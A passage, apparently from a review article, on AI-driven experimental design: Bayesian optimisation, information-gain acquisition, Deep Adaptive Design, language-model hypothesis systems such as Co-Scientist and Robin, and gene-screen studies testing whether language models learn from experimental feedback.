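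The run at 100 °C gives only 45%. Refitting the surrogate lowers every prediction above 80 °C but leaves those below it unchanged, because with this pattern of correlation a result affects predictions only up to the next tested temperature. The highest expected improvement is now at 70 °C, so the chemist runs the reaction there in round 2 and gets 68%, a new best.

### Batches, costs and stopping

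In round 1 the three highest scores belong to 90, 100 and 110 °C. These temperatures are so close that their results would partly repeat one another, so a laboratory that can run three reactions at once should spread out its choices. A simple way to do this is to pick 100 °C, pretend that it gave exactly the predicted yield, refit the surrogate and score the remaining temperatures again. The predictions stay the same, but the uncertainty near 100 °C shrinks, so the score for 90 °C drops from 3.1 to 2.1 and the score for 110 °C from 3.1 to 1.4. Repeating these steps gives a batch of 100, 90 and 120 °C.

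If experiments differ in cost, the chemist can divide each experiment's score by its cost. Suppose runs at 100 °C and above need a pressure vessel and cost twice as much. The score for 100 °C then falls to 1.6 per unit of cost, and 90 °C, at 3.1, becomes the better choice. Frazier also covers methods that combine expensive tests with cheaper, less accurate sources of information.

A chemist can also use these scores to decide when to stop. The highest expected improvement was 3.2 points before round 1 and 1.6 before round 2. After the 68% result, it is 0.6, at 60 °C. A chemist who would not pay for another run with an expected gain of 0.6 points of yield should stop. But this rule counts only the expected gain from the next test, so it can end the search too early when a test is worth running mainly for the later experiments it makes possible.

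### Looking for an explanation

Suppose the chemist wants to know why the yield falls at high temperature. Heat might destroy the catalyst or the product. The chemist could heat the catalyst to 100 °C, let it cool, and run the reaction at 70 °C. The yield will be low if heat destroys the catalyst, and 68% again if heat destroys the product. Neither outcome beats the current best, so the expected improvement is zero. But if the two explanations are equally likely, the test provides one bit of information about which is right.

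For questions like this, the acquisition rule should be expected information gain, with the competing explanations as the hypotheses. This rule favours experiments where the explanations predict clearly different results, whether or not any of those results is desirable.

*LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of rule on simulated systems with hidden laws. On NewtonBench, a set of physics problems with altered laws of nature, Bayesian optimisation led to numerically accurate equations in 69% of tasks, but the equations had the right form in only 25%. The search had collected data that many wrong laws could fit. An equation-fitting program with a fixed set of data did about as well, with 75% numerically accurate and 24% of the right form.

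On enzyme reactions, the information-seeking rule found the right form of the law in 32% of tasks, compared with 5% for Bayesian optimisation. On NewtonBench, it did so in only 11%. Its success rate on the enzyme reactions fell from 78% on the easy tasks to zero on the hard ones, which used mechanisms outside the standard textbook set. Kabra and colleagues suggest that its list of candidate laws was too limited.

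### Planning more than one step ahead

Most acquisition rules are greedy, choosing the best next experiment as if it were the last. *Deep Adaptive Design* (Foster, Ivanova and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a line that must be divided by two cuts into three pieces as equal as possible. The best single cut is in the middle, but the second cut can then only halve one of the halves, leaving one half and two quarters. Planning both cuts together would put them at one third and two thirds.

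Foster and colleagues found the same effect in a search for a signal source on a line, with two measurements and a prior centred on zero. The most informative single measurement is at zero. But the signal's strength depends only on the distance to the source, so a reading there doesn't show which side the source is on. Their planning method measured first at about −0.4, which is less informative on its own but makes the two measurements together more informative.

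Planning ahead by brute force quickly becomes expensive. With ten possible experiments and two possible outcomes for each, there are $20^5$, or 3.2 million, ways for five rounds to go. Deep Adaptive Design, or DAD, does the planning before the real experiment starts, by training a neural network in simulation. The network takes the results so far as input and gives the next experiment as output. Training repeats these steps many times:

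1. Draw a "true" answer $\theta_0$ from the prior.
2. Let the network choose a whole series of $T$ experiments, and simulate each result from $\theta_0$.
3. Draw $L$ decoy answers $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_L$ from the same prior.
4. Score how well the complete record of experiments and results, $h_T$, picks out the true answer from the decoys:

$$\log \frac{p(h_T \mid \theta_0)}{\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L} p(h_T \mid \theta_\ell)}.$$

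5. Adjust the network to raise the score.

The average score never exceeds the total expected information gain of the series, and approaches it as the number of decoys grows. Because the score depends on the whole series, the network can learn to choose a less informative experiment now if it leads to more informative ones later.

Foster and colleagues tested DAD on a search for two hidden sources in a two-dimensional plane, with 30 measurements. The network learned to explore in a spiral and then measure repeatedly near any strong signal. It gained at least a fifth more information than a fixed design or a greedy adaptive method. In a simulated epidemic with only four observations, its advantage over a fixed design was 4%.

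It is unclear how much of this came from planning ahead. The greedy method also had to approximate the posterior after every result, and Foster and colleagues suggest that errors in the approximation may have held it back. In the search for two sources, it did no better than the fixed design, which suggests that its lack of planning ahead was not the only problem.

Speed was the original reason for developing DAD. It made all 30 choices in 0.05 seconds, while the greedy method needed about two and a half hours. Speed matters much less in a laboratory where each round takes six days than in a survey, where a participant is waiting for the next question. The better reason to use such a policy in that laboratory is that it plans ahead.

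Later work has removed some of DAD's restrictions. The original method needs a formula for the probability of each result. *Implicit Deep Adaptive Design* (Ivanova, Foster and colleagues, 2021) extended it to simulators that can generate results without such a formula. *Step-DAD* (2025) keeps training the network during the real experiment, which tailors the policy to the results so far. A laboratory with days between rounds has plenty of time for this extra training.

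DAD is also designed for experiments with settings that vary continuously, like temperature, and *Active Inference with People* (2026) notes that DAD may struggle with discrete choices. Lejeune Herman and colleagues designed their screening method for such choices, with every factor set either high or low. They also tested a greedy rule that used the same statistical model. In the simulations with 26 factors, the planned policy did slightly better than the fixed design, but the greedy rule, with an F1 of 0.43, did slightly worse, so feedback helped there only when combined with planning.

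### Adding a language model

All these methods need a set of hypotheses, the possible experiments and the probability of each result. Language models can supply all three for questions that nobody has written down as equations. Researchers have combined language models with experimental design in several ways, which differ in how much they leave to the model.

*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) tests a combination of a language model and a statistical method on Twenty Questions. The language model lists possible objects, proposes questions, and estimates how likely each answer would be for each object. The statistical method removes objects that conflict with earlier answers, gives the rest equal weight, calculates each question's expected information gain, and selects the question with the highest.

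This method raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points, across several models and three categories of object, over prompting the model to ask good questions. When OpenAI's GPT-4o had to identify a hidden animal, success rose from 45% to 93%. A simpler method, which asks the question that splits the remaining objects most evenly, reached 83%.

Variants of the system show where the improvement came from. When GPT-4o judged for itself which of the same candidate questions was most informative, it succeeded 70% of the time. When the system calculated information gain but did not remove objects that conflicted with earlier answers, success fell to 25%. Choudhury and colleagues found that the model often proposed objects that earlier answers had already ruled out, so calculating information gain is useful only if the system's beliefs reflect those answers.

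BED-LLM is slow because it queries the model many times for each question. Two groups instead use expected information gain as a reward in training, so that the model learns to ask informative questions directly. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) describes one version, called ASIG. During training, the language model supplies the hypotheses and probabilities, as in BED-LLM, and the statistical part uses them to calculate a reward for each question. Hartmann and colleagues treat knowing when to stop asking as a separate skill, which the model learns through another reward for guessing correctly in few turns.

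ASIG more than doubled the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model, but raised the rate of a model twice that size by only 4.2 and 1.8 percentage points in the two categories tested. It beat BED-LLM in two of four comparisons and ran 25 to 36 times faster.

Kriz and colleagues trained the reasoning that a model writes before each question. They got the probabilities from outside that model, using a fixed list of 200 animals as the hypotheses and a larger model, GPT-5, to estimate the answers. The trained model, a small version of Google's Gemma 4, solved more games than the untrained one in all four categories tested, including three it had not been trained on. It also beat BED-LLM and ASIG in most categories, and took 39 seconds per game, compared with 2,376 for BED-LLM. Without the training, the model did worse when it reasoned before each question.

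The choice of hypotheses mattered here too. When Kriz and colleagues trained a model on a list of only mammals, it did worse than the untrained model at identifying other animals. Unexpectedly, it was also worse at identifying mammals than a model trained on a list of all kinds of animals.

They also tried rewarding the model for the information it gained over several questions instead of one. The model trained to look two steps ahead did far better in a task designed so that an uninformative first step makes later steps useful. The benefit was small in ordinary Twenty Questions, as expected, because halving the possibilities at each turn is already close to the best plan.

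How much BED-LLM helps is uncertain. Choudhury and colleagues found that it helped in every setting they tried, including with an 8-billion-parameter model. Kriz and colleagues found only a modest improvement, and Hartmann and colleagues found that it did worse than the unaided model in one of their four settings. They used their own version of the method, which may explain part of the difference in results.

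### Language models that propose mechanisms

In Twenty Questions, the kind of answer is known, but a scientific hypothesis is often an equation or a network of causes that nobody has listed. In Kabra and colleagues' LLM-AutoSciLab, a small language model generates many possible mechanisms. A larger model uses these mechanisms to propose a main hypothesis, some alternatives, and a range of experiments that might tell them apart. The system's numerical part fits each mechanism to the data and picks the experiment for which their predictions differ most. It then refits the leading mechanism to random resamples of the data. If the same mechanism keeps emerging, the system switches from comparing mechanisms to measuring the constants in the best one.

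With the small model GPT-4o-mini, the system found the right form of the law in 68% of NewtonBench tasks, compared with 6% for the same model working alone. On the enzyme reactions, it narrowly beat the classical information-seeking rule overall, 35% to 32%. The classical rule did better on the easy tasks, 78% to 56%, but the new system led 43% to zero on the hard ones. Language models helped most when the standard list of mechanisms was too short. Across the benchmarks, which included simulated gene networks, the strongest competing methods that choose their own experiments needed 2.3 to 4.6 times as many experiments to match the new system.

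*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) gives the language model a smaller role, using it only to propose new mechanisms when the existing ones fit the data poorly. The system uses Bayesian inference to assign each mechanism a probability, then runs the experiment for which the probable mechanisms' predictions differ most.

Murphy's system predicted the results of new experiments more accurately than LLM-AutoSciLab after the same number of tests on the same enzyme reactions. But the comparison covers only the 115 of 171 runs in which a version of LLM-AutoSciLab produced a usable answer at every stage. Murphy's system also started with the nine basic mechanisms from which the benchmark was built, so some of its advantage may come from a better prior.

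For three of the tasks, Murphy also shows the law that each system had found after 15 experiments. Each system's laws predicted accurately in two of the three tasks. In the task that LLM-AutoSciLab failed, it proposed a law in which the reaction rate grows with roughly the 26th power of temperature. In the task that Murphy's system failed, the true rate keeps rising as more of the starting material is added, but the system had settled on a law in which the rate levels off.

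To separate the choice of experiments from the interpretation of results, Murphy gave a language model all the data the system had collected and asked it to predict new results directly. The language model did worse than the explicit equations the system had fitted, on both the enzyme reactions and simulated diabetes patients. The system therefore needed the equations to make good use of well-chosen experiments.

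## How good are the experiments that AI proposes first?

Guessing games and simulated enzymes show how well a system chooses between experiments, but not whether its proposals work in a real laboratory. The best laboratory evidence comes from two papers that *Nature* published in May 2026. One describes Google's Co-Scientist, and the other describes Robin, from the research non-profit FutureHouse. Both systems read the literature and proposed new uses for existing compounds. People tested some of the proposals on human cells, and several worked.

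### Drugs chosen by reading

Co-Scientist starts from a research goal written in plain language. Before anyone runs an experiment, several agents built on Google's Gemini model search the literature, write hypotheses, criticise them and compare them in pairs (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*). Each win raises a hypothesis's Elo rating, a scoring method from chess, and the system meanwhile keeps refining the hypotheses.

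For the first laboratory test, Google's team used the system to search a list of 2,300 approved drugs for ones that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists read the 30 top-ranked proposals and picked five to try on cultured leukaemia cells. For the second test, the system had to find drugs with no earlier preclinical evidence against this leukaemia. The third test used miniature liver tissue grown from human cells to look for drugs against severe liver scarring.

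Robin does more of the reasoning itself. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave the system only the name of a disease, dry age-related macular degeneration, which is a major cause of blindness. Robin searched 151 papers and proposed ten possible mechanisms, with a laboratory test for each. The test it ranked highest measures how well certain cells at the back of the eye engulf debris. Robin then used about 400 papers to propose 30 drugs that might make the cells engulf more. People tested the top candidates and gave Robin the results to analyze, and it then proposed a second set of drugs.

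| Search | Treatments tested | Worked in cells |
|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia, first set | 5 | 3 |
| Co-Scientist, leukaemia, no earlier evidence | 3 | 1 |
| Co-Scientist, liver scarring | 3 | 2 |
| Robin, macular degeneration, two rounds | 15 or 20 | 3 |

Robin's total number of treatments is uncertain. Ghareeb and colleagues describe five treatments in the first round and ten in the second, but their list of drugs and doses contains 20. FutureHouse's own account, *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025), gives ten for the first round, which would explain the difference.

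Across all four searches, about a third of the treatments worked. Judging that rate requires knowing how often other drugs would have worked in the same tests, and only the liver study includes such a comparison. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that Gary Peltz, the Stanford geneticist who ran the study, also tested two drugs he chose himself, both prominent in the literature on liver scarring, and neither helped. This is encouraging for the AI, but the comparison covers only five drugs. If two of the five work and it makes no difference who proposed them, both will still be among the AI's three 30% of the time.

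Working in cultured cells is also a modest standard for a drug. Binimetinib, one of the three successes in the first leukaemia set, inhibited most of the leukaemia cell lines at only a few nanomolar. But an earlier clinical trial had found it of limited use on its own in patients whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist proposed giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead, and tests on cultured cells can't show whether it would help them more.

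The one success without earlier evidence, a compound called KIRA6, gave mixed results. In one leukaemia cell line, 10 nanomolar halved the cells' viability, while non-cancerous control cells needed 180 nanomolar. Gottweis and colleagues emphasise this 18-fold gap. But two of the other three leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so KIRA6 was more toxic to the control cells than to those two lines.

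### How much the literature already implied

Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) describes the hypotheses in both papers as "largely straightforward" predictions that a given drug will work for a given disease. Robin's first success, Y-27632, fits this description. The compound blocks an enzyme called Rho kinase. Ghareeb and colleagues traced the idea to a single paper in Robin's search, which had already shown that Y-27632 helps a type of eye cell engulf more material. Robin added the suggestion that this could treat dry macular degeneration.

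Robin's best-known proposal, ripasudil, came in the second round. Ripasudil blocks the same enzyme as Y-27632, and doctors in Japan already use it to treat glaucoma. In the preprint, it increased engulfing 7.5-fold by Robin's analysis and 1.75-fold by a human's. Robin's figure is 1.89-fold in the *Nature* version, according to *Put the Lab in the Loop*. Ripasudil outperformed Y-27632, which Ghareeb and colleagues present as a sign that Robin used feedback to refine its ideas. However, they used ripasudil at five times the concentration, and they say that a definitive comparison would require testing more doses. A reader who trusted the original paper on Y-27632 could have proposed ripasudil in the first round.

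The third compound, KL001, is the most original of Robin's successes. It acts on the cells' daily rhythm, and Rodriques and colleagues know of no earlier proposal to improve engulfing this way.

An idea that the literature implies can still be valuable if nobody has acted on it. Ghareeb and colleagues give the example of dabrafenib, a cancer drug. Researchers had worked out how it acts by 2010, but they discovered that it protects hearing only ten years later, through a broad drug screen, even though this effect follows from its known action. A system that reliably noticed such connections could save years without any new theory.

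Co-Scientist found a connection of this kind in microbiology. José Penadés and Tiago Costa, of Imperial College London, had discovered that certain pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic-resistance genes spread between species of bacteria by using tails from a variety of bacteria-infecting viruses. Before publishing, they asked Co-Scientist how the DNA spreads. Within two days, its top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding. According to Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?*, Penadés compared this to finding the missing piece of a puzzle whose other pieces were already in print. Costa said the pair's own thinking had got stuck in a rut.

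This is strong evidence that an AI can reach a correct and useful hypothesis by reading. But only Penadés and Costa's experiments could show that the hypothesis was correct, and the AI proposed it alongside what Quanta Magazine calls "a collection of not very good ideas". A laboratory without their results would have had to decide whether the top-ranked idea was worth months of work.

### Picking from the list

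It is unclear how well these systems can pick out their own best ideas. Gottweis and colleagues found that Elo ratings kept rising as Co-Scientist spent more computing time on 203 research goals. The system produced these ratings by comparing its own ideas, so the increase doesn't show that the later ideas were right. In a small blind test, experts ranked its output against that of three other models on 11 problems. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but four equally good systems would each average 2.5.

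Robin's ranking has a similar limitation. On average, 7.25 of its top ten proposals were also in the experts' top ten, more than twice what random choice would give. The language model that did the ranking was more consistent than the experts. When shown the same pair again, it made the same choice 88% of the time, while the experts did so 61% of the time. Neither figure measures whether the higher-ranked drugs were more likely to work.

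Murphy's system for enzyme reactions checks every candidate mechanism against the data, so it doesn't rely on the language model to pick the best one. This works well when each check takes seconds of computing, but a long list of mixed quality is much less useful when each check requires growing cells for a week.

### An optics experiment designed overnight

In 2014, Mario Krenn, a doctoral student in physics in Vienna, was working on a problem where proposed designs were easy to check. He wanted to produce a particular quantum state of light. Experiments of this kind send a laser beam through an arrangement of lenses, crystals and mirrors, and his group had spent months at the blackboard without finding an arrangement that worked. Krenn wrote a program called Melvin to search for arrangements, left it running overnight, and had a design by morning. His adviser, Anton Zeilinger, liked the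 design and thought the group had missed it because it was asymmetric and the state they wanted was symmetric.

Melvin's design worked. Quantum theory predicts what each optical component does to light, so a program can calculate the state that an arrangement will produce, compare it with the target and try another arrangement. Melvin had repeated this cycle many times in simulation before anyone saw the design, its first to reach the laboratory.

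The experiment could also reveal little about the laws of physics, because the calculation relied on them being right. The main uncertainty was whether people could build and run the apparatus, which took four more years. Robert Fickler, who worked on the experiment, told Quanta Magazine, "I felt we could have come up with it as well," but "we didn't." He said Melvin's contribution was more about speed than creative insight.

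No comparable calculation predicts whether a drug will make eye cells engulf more debris. Krenn later used AI to generate research ideas from millions of papers and, with no simulator to filter them, asked more than 100 researchers to rate them. About a quarter of the ideas scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for interest, and most scored 1.

### What reading cannot supply

In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) accept that AI systems are already useful collaborators. But they argue that these systems can't yet do natural science on their own, and that larger models and better tools won't be enough to change this.

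One of their reasons is that people still choose the problems. Penadés made the same point, calling the question "the most valuable thing". Robin is a partial exception. FutureHouse chose the disease and the aim of finding a drug, but Robin chose the mechanism to target and the test to use.

They also argue that published papers leave out much of what laboratories know. Their main example is the search for solid materials that carry charge in batteries. Experienced researchers know which recipes tend to produce impurities and which measurements reflect the shape of a sample more than the material itself, but they rarely write this down.

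The drug successes don't refute this claim, because people supplied the practical knowledge. Robin suggested feeding the eye cells fragments of light-sensing cells, but the team used fluorescent beads, which were easier to get. Robin's outlines of experiments also lacked the detail a technician would need to carry them out. These shortcomings did little harm because the drugs were easy to obtain and the tests used established methods. They would matter far more for a new battery material, because someone has to work out how to make it before it can be tested.

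Papers also leave out most failed attempts, which makes a reader's prior too optimistic. Suppose ten laboratories each try a similar compound, two succeed, and only those two publish. Under Laplace's rule of succession, a reader who starts with no opinion and sees only the published results would give the next compound a 75% chance of success. With all ten results, the estimate would be 25%. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that Co-Scientist lacks access to negative results.

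Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Raccuglia and colleagues in which a model trained on unpublished failed attempts did better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making a family of crystals. This supports the claim that failures contain useful information. It also suggests that the problem could be remedied if laboratories recorded their failures so that AI systems could learn from them.

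After a language model has learned from text, developers usually train it further to give answers that people prefer. Bisht and colleagues argue that this preference training makes the model's proposals less original by pulling them towards the consensus. They asked 12 leading models from four providers for scientific hypotheses and found that the answers converged on similar ideas. Shared training text could also produce this result, so it doesn't show that preference training is the cause. Either way, a laboratory that asked several models for experiments might get variations on one idea, with overlapping results.

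KL001 and the bacterial hypothesis show that language models can propose useful new ideas despite their pull towards consensus. Bisht and colleagues accept that models can connect separate fields, but think a model is unlikely to propose something that contradicts what it has read. Their example is Dan Shechtman's 1982 discovery of a crystal pattern that was impossible under the accepted theory. None of the successes from Co-Scientist or Robin contradicted accepted theory in this way. But such discoveries are rare among human scientists too, and the cases of Costa and Krenn's group show that experts can also overlook good ideas out of habit.

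Bisht and colleagues doubt that more agents would help, because agents that criticise and rank ideas can only reorder what the underlying model produces. They cite a finding that the choice of model accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success on scientific tasks, and the surrounding system for only 1.5%. If so, better models should improve first proposals more than elaborate tournaments do. Robin generated its hypotheses with o4-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, so a similar system built on current models may well do better.

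Their last complaint is that most benchmarks score single predictions and include no feedback from physical experiments. The tests of Co-Scientist have the same limitation, since each checked a single set of proposals, and the results of the first leukaemia set did not inform the second. They are good evidence about first proposals but don't show whether Co-Scientist could use a disappointing result. The replayed gene searches, in which language models did best in the early rounds, are among the few tests that cover a whole series of experiments.

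### The failures that nobody counts

The reported success rates for first proposals are hard to interpret. The oncologists chose five of Co-Scientist's 30 leukaemia drugs to test, so the three successes reflect both the AI's proposals and the oncologists' choices. The other 25 drugs might have done much worse. Five tests are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely, because three successes are statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

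Selection between projects can mislead even more. Suppose 100 laboratories each ask an AI for five drugs, and each drug has a 5% chance of working. About 23 of the laboratories will find at least one that works. If only those 23 publish, their papers will show an average success rate of about 22%, more than four times the true rate, even if every paper reports its results accurately. Robin's developers also generated proposals for ten other diseases, but the paper reports laboratory tests for only one disease.

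Bisht and colleagues recommend a central register of every AI-generated hypothesis. If researchers recorded the hypotheses before testing them, the register would include those that failed. It would still not show how well the same laboratory would have done without the AI. Google's team could have found this out for leukaemia by also testing one group of drugs drawn at random from the 2,300 and another that the oncologists had picked without seeing Co-Scientist's list.

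## Do language models change course when results come in?

Replayed gene searches, unlike tests of first proposals, can show whether a system would learn from a disappointing result. To test this, researchers can run the same search twice and hide or falsify the results the second time. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026, and at first they reached opposite conclusions.

### The scrambled-results test

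Early evidence favoured language models. When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the genes, the agent that Roohani and colleagues built in 2024 found an average of 21% more hits over five rounds than the best competing Bayesian optimisation method for each dataset. The lead grew to 46% when the researchers left out essential genes, which cells need to survive and which show up as hits in almost any screen. On an unpublished dataset, which the model couldn't have memorised, the agent found nearly twice as many hits as the best competitor.

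But the lead was largest in the early rounds, when there were few results to learn from. Gupta, Hartford and Liu, in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, suspected that the agent was relying on what it had read. In a direct test reported in September 2025, they shuffled the outcomes among the genes after each round of 128, so that a gene with no effect might appear as a hit. The model still received a history with the usual format and the right number of hits, but it no longer showed which genes mattered.

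If the agent had been learning from its results, scrambling them should have lowered its score. On a dataset about interleukin-2, another signalling protein, Claude 3.5 Sonnet found an average of 59.4 hits with true results and 57.6 with scrambled ones. Across all five datasets, it found a total of 265 hits with true results and 270 with scrambled ones. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2 7B, each found 7% to 8% more hits when the results were scrambled.

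The results did contain information that a better method could use. Gupta and colleagues gave the small models' internal numerical descriptions of each gene to two classical methods. Linear UCB, which fits a linear model to the results and then applies the upper confidence bound, beat the language model agent in eight of ten comparisons. A Gaussian process beat the agent in only five, but it found 147.8 hits on interleukin-2, compared with 39.4 for the agent using Llama.

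The same paper also describes a hybrid method called LLMNN. The language model names five promising genes, and a program fills the rest of the batch with the genes most similar to them. With Claude 4 Sonnet, one version found 179.4 hits on interleukin-2. When random genes replaced the model's five, the total fell to 76. The model's knowledge of biology therefore helped, even if the model made poor use of results.

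This test is now old, since all three models that received scrambled results date from 2024. Gupta and colleagues also couldn't reproduce some of the agent's original scores, possibly because Anthropic had updated the model. On one dataset, the agent found 31.6 hits instead of the 60.7 first reported. The test also ran for only five rounds, which gave a model four chances to react to results. Roohani and colleagues had seen a benefit from results in a 30-round search, which gave the model 29 chances, and this difference may explain part of the disagreement.

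### A newer model that did respond

The biotechnology company Owkin replied in March 2026 with *Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues, 2026). The study used data from Cell Painting, a technique in which dyes mark the parts of a cell and software measures thousands of features in microscope images. The data covered about 8,000 genes that researchers had switched off one at a time. The language model picked 100 genes in each of ten rounds, trying to find those that changed a given feature, such as the brightness of the nucleus. Wainrib and colleagues repeated the search ten times for each of ten features.

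Claude Sonnet 4.6 found an average of 29.3 hits with true results, 20.4 with no results, and 18.4 with scrambled results. Random choice averaged 11.0. True results helped on all ten features, by 1.5 to 26.1 hits.

Records of individual searches show how the results helped. In one search where the model received no results, it found 13 hits in the first three rounds and only 15 in the other seven, as it worked through the kinds of gene it had started with. When the model did receive results and one member of a protein complex was a hit, it went on to test the other members, which is the same inference as in the invented pathway.

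Scrambled results could leave the model worse off than no results. On the feature where true results helped most, the model found 43.1 hits with true results, 17.0 with none and 12.5 with scrambled ones. Wainrib and colleagues found that the scrambled results led it to pursue families of genes that only appeared promising. A model that ignored its results would not have been misled this way.

The previous version, Claude Sonnet 4.5, found 21.8 hits with results and 20.1 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Part of the reason may be that about 45% of the genes it proposed were not on the list of available genes it had been given, and the software filled their places at random. None of its first-round proposals had this problem, but by the sixth round about 60% did. The model could therefore have drawn the right conclusion from a result and still wasted much of the next batch.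 Sonnet 4.6 made this mistake with only 9% of its proposals, although it also differed from Sonnet 4.5 in other ways that could have mattered.

The model also had help interpreting the results. After each round, the software gave it the five most common prefixes among the hits' names. Genes with similar names often belong to the same family, so the list helped show which families the hits came from. The version without results received no such list. The experiment shows that the whole system learned from its results, but not how much the language model would have learned without the list.

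### What the control conditions measure

Comparing true results with scrambled ones shows whether a model uses results, but it overstates how much they help, because a model that acts on false results can do worse than one that has none. Sonnet 4.6 found 10.9 more hits with true results than with scrambled results, and 8.9 more than with no results.

In September 2026, Edwards and colleagues at the biotechnology company Genentech withheld the results instead. They still gave their models a list of the genes already tested, so the models could avoid repeats, but didn't show which ones were hits. Each search had ten rounds of 100 genes. The table gives the number of hits as a multiple of the number expected from random choice.

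| Model | With results | Without results | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.71 | 4.38 | 7% |
| GLM-5.1 | 4.00 | 3.65 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.86 | 3.55 | 8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.00 | 2.72 | 9% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 2.65 | 2.32 | 12% |

All five models did worse without results, which suggests that language models do use feedback. But the losses were small. Sonnet 4.6 lost 30% of its hits in the Owkin study when it had no results.

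The choice of data probably explains some of this difference. Edwards and colleagues included only test screens in which a strong language model could predict some of the hits from the description alone. This favours searches where reading is useful, which leaves less for feedback to add. The Owkin searches also tested an eighth of the available genes, against about a twentieth in the Genentech study, so the model would have run out of its best initial ideas sooner. The count of name beginnings may have helped too.

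Comparing scores with and without results is also more informative than checking whether the model's choices change. Roohani and colleagues noted that their agent chose more similar genes from one run to the next when it could see results. This shows that the results affected its choices, but not that they improved them. *When Does Feedback Help?* (2026) gives an example with a trained policy, not a language model, that chooses electrical pulses for a simulated cell. In one task, the policy's second pulse depended on the current measured after the first. This improved its predictions very slightly, and a simple threshold rule made the same choices. In another task, the policy chose the same two pulses in all 1,200 runs, and hiding the measurements changed nothing. The paper recommends comparing every such system with both a fixed design and a version that cannot see its observations.

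The comparison with classical methods has also changed since 2025. In the Genentech tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, found 4.81 times as many hits as random choice. Two recent methods that learn each screen from scratch, BioBO and Probability-of-Hit, reached 2.59 and 2.41. Classical methods can still do well if they have data from other screens. One that used patterns in which genes had been hits together in the past reached 4.49, more than most of the language models.

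### Handing over after three rounds

If language models contain a lot of biological knowledge but make limited use of results, it makes sense to have them start the search and let another method finish it. Edwards and colleagues built such a system, AssayLoop, which pairs a language model with a small neural network called AssayFormer.

AssayBench-Loop is a collection of 1,389 past CRISPR screens. AssayFormer learned from the 1,349 dated before 2021. The researchers used 20 screens from 2021 to make design decisions and kept 20 later ones for the final test.

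AssayFormer's training had three stages:

1. A statistical method gives each gene a list of ten numbers, so that genes with similar records in past screens have similar lists.
2. The network sees the results for a random set of up to 1,024 genes from a past screen, and learns to predict which of the others were hits.
3. The network plays through whole searches of ten rounds and receives a reward after each round.

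The reward in round $t$ is

$$r_t = \text{hits found with results} - \text{hits found without results},$$

where the second number comes from a copy of the network that cannot see the results so far. AssayFormer therefore earns nothing for choosing genes that are hits in almost every screen, because the copy would choose them too. When Edwards and colleagues rewarded the final score instead, AssayFormer reached 4.29 times chance, compared with 4.83 under the original reward.

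During a search, AssayFormer turns the description of the screen and the results so far into another list of ten numbers, $u$. It then gives each untested gene $g$ the score

$$a(g) = u \cdot v_g + b_g,$$

where $v_g$ is the gene's own list and $b_g$ is an adjustment for that gene. The next batch consists of the 100 genes with the highest scores. Each new result changes $u$, and so can change the ranking of every untested gene at once.

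The lists of numbers worked best when they came from past screens. Lists based on written descriptions of genes produced a score of only 2.60. The lists that best captured relationships in standard biology databases were among the least useful, which suggests that past screens contain patterns missing from the literature. AssayFormer's score more than doubled as the number of training screens grew from one to 1,349, with no sign of levelling off. Making the network almost 40 times larger hardly helped.

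In AssayLoop, the language model sees the results of each of its three batches, and AssayFormer then takes over with all 300 results. The researchers chose three batches after trying different handover points on the 2021 screens. The table compares AssayLoop with its parts, after each had tested about 5% of the genes in a screen.

| Who chose the genes | Multiple of chance | Share of all hits found |
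|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.71 | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.81 | 25.2% |
| AssayFormer | 4.83 | 23.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, then AssayFormer | 5.67 | 27.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, then AssayFormer | 5.67 | 27.6% |

The combined system beat both of its parts, but the size of its lead depends on the measure. Adding AssayFormer to GPT-5.6 Sol raised the multiple of chance by 18% but the share of hits by only 10%. The multiple doesn't penalize choosing a real gene that is missing from the screen's data, and AssayFormer chose more such genes. Not penalizing these choices is fair because a live laboratory could have tested the genes, but nobody knows how many would have been hits.

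A language model tends to stay close to its first proposals. Gemini's choices within a screen were about as varied as if they had been spread evenly over 35 groups of biological pathways, compared with 47 for the system that combines a language model with AssayFormer and 57 for random choice. AssayFormer is weak at choosing experiments without results, but it gained much more from results than any of the language models did.

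The handover to AssayFormer also worked when a weaker language model, GLM-5.1, started. The pair scored 5.27, more than any language model working alone. A laboratory with a good policy for the later rounds therefore gains less from using the best available language model.

Another option is to train the language model itself. Edwards and colleagues trained Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters, first on searches by the stronger GLM-5.1 and then by trial and error on past screens. Its score rose from 2.65 to 3.69. Most of the improvement came from imitating GLM-5.1, and the trained model still did worse than both GLM-5.1 and AssayFormer.

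AssayLoop has not yet chosen genes for a live experiment. In the replays, every result is a fixed "hit" or "miss", whereas real measurements vary when a laboratory repeats them. AssayFormer also depends on having many similar experiments to learn from. Its score fell only from 4.83 to 4.59 when the researchers left out all the training screens of the type being tested, but the omitted screens were still CRISPR screens, and a new kind of experiment would have no comparable archive.

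### One recommendation or many

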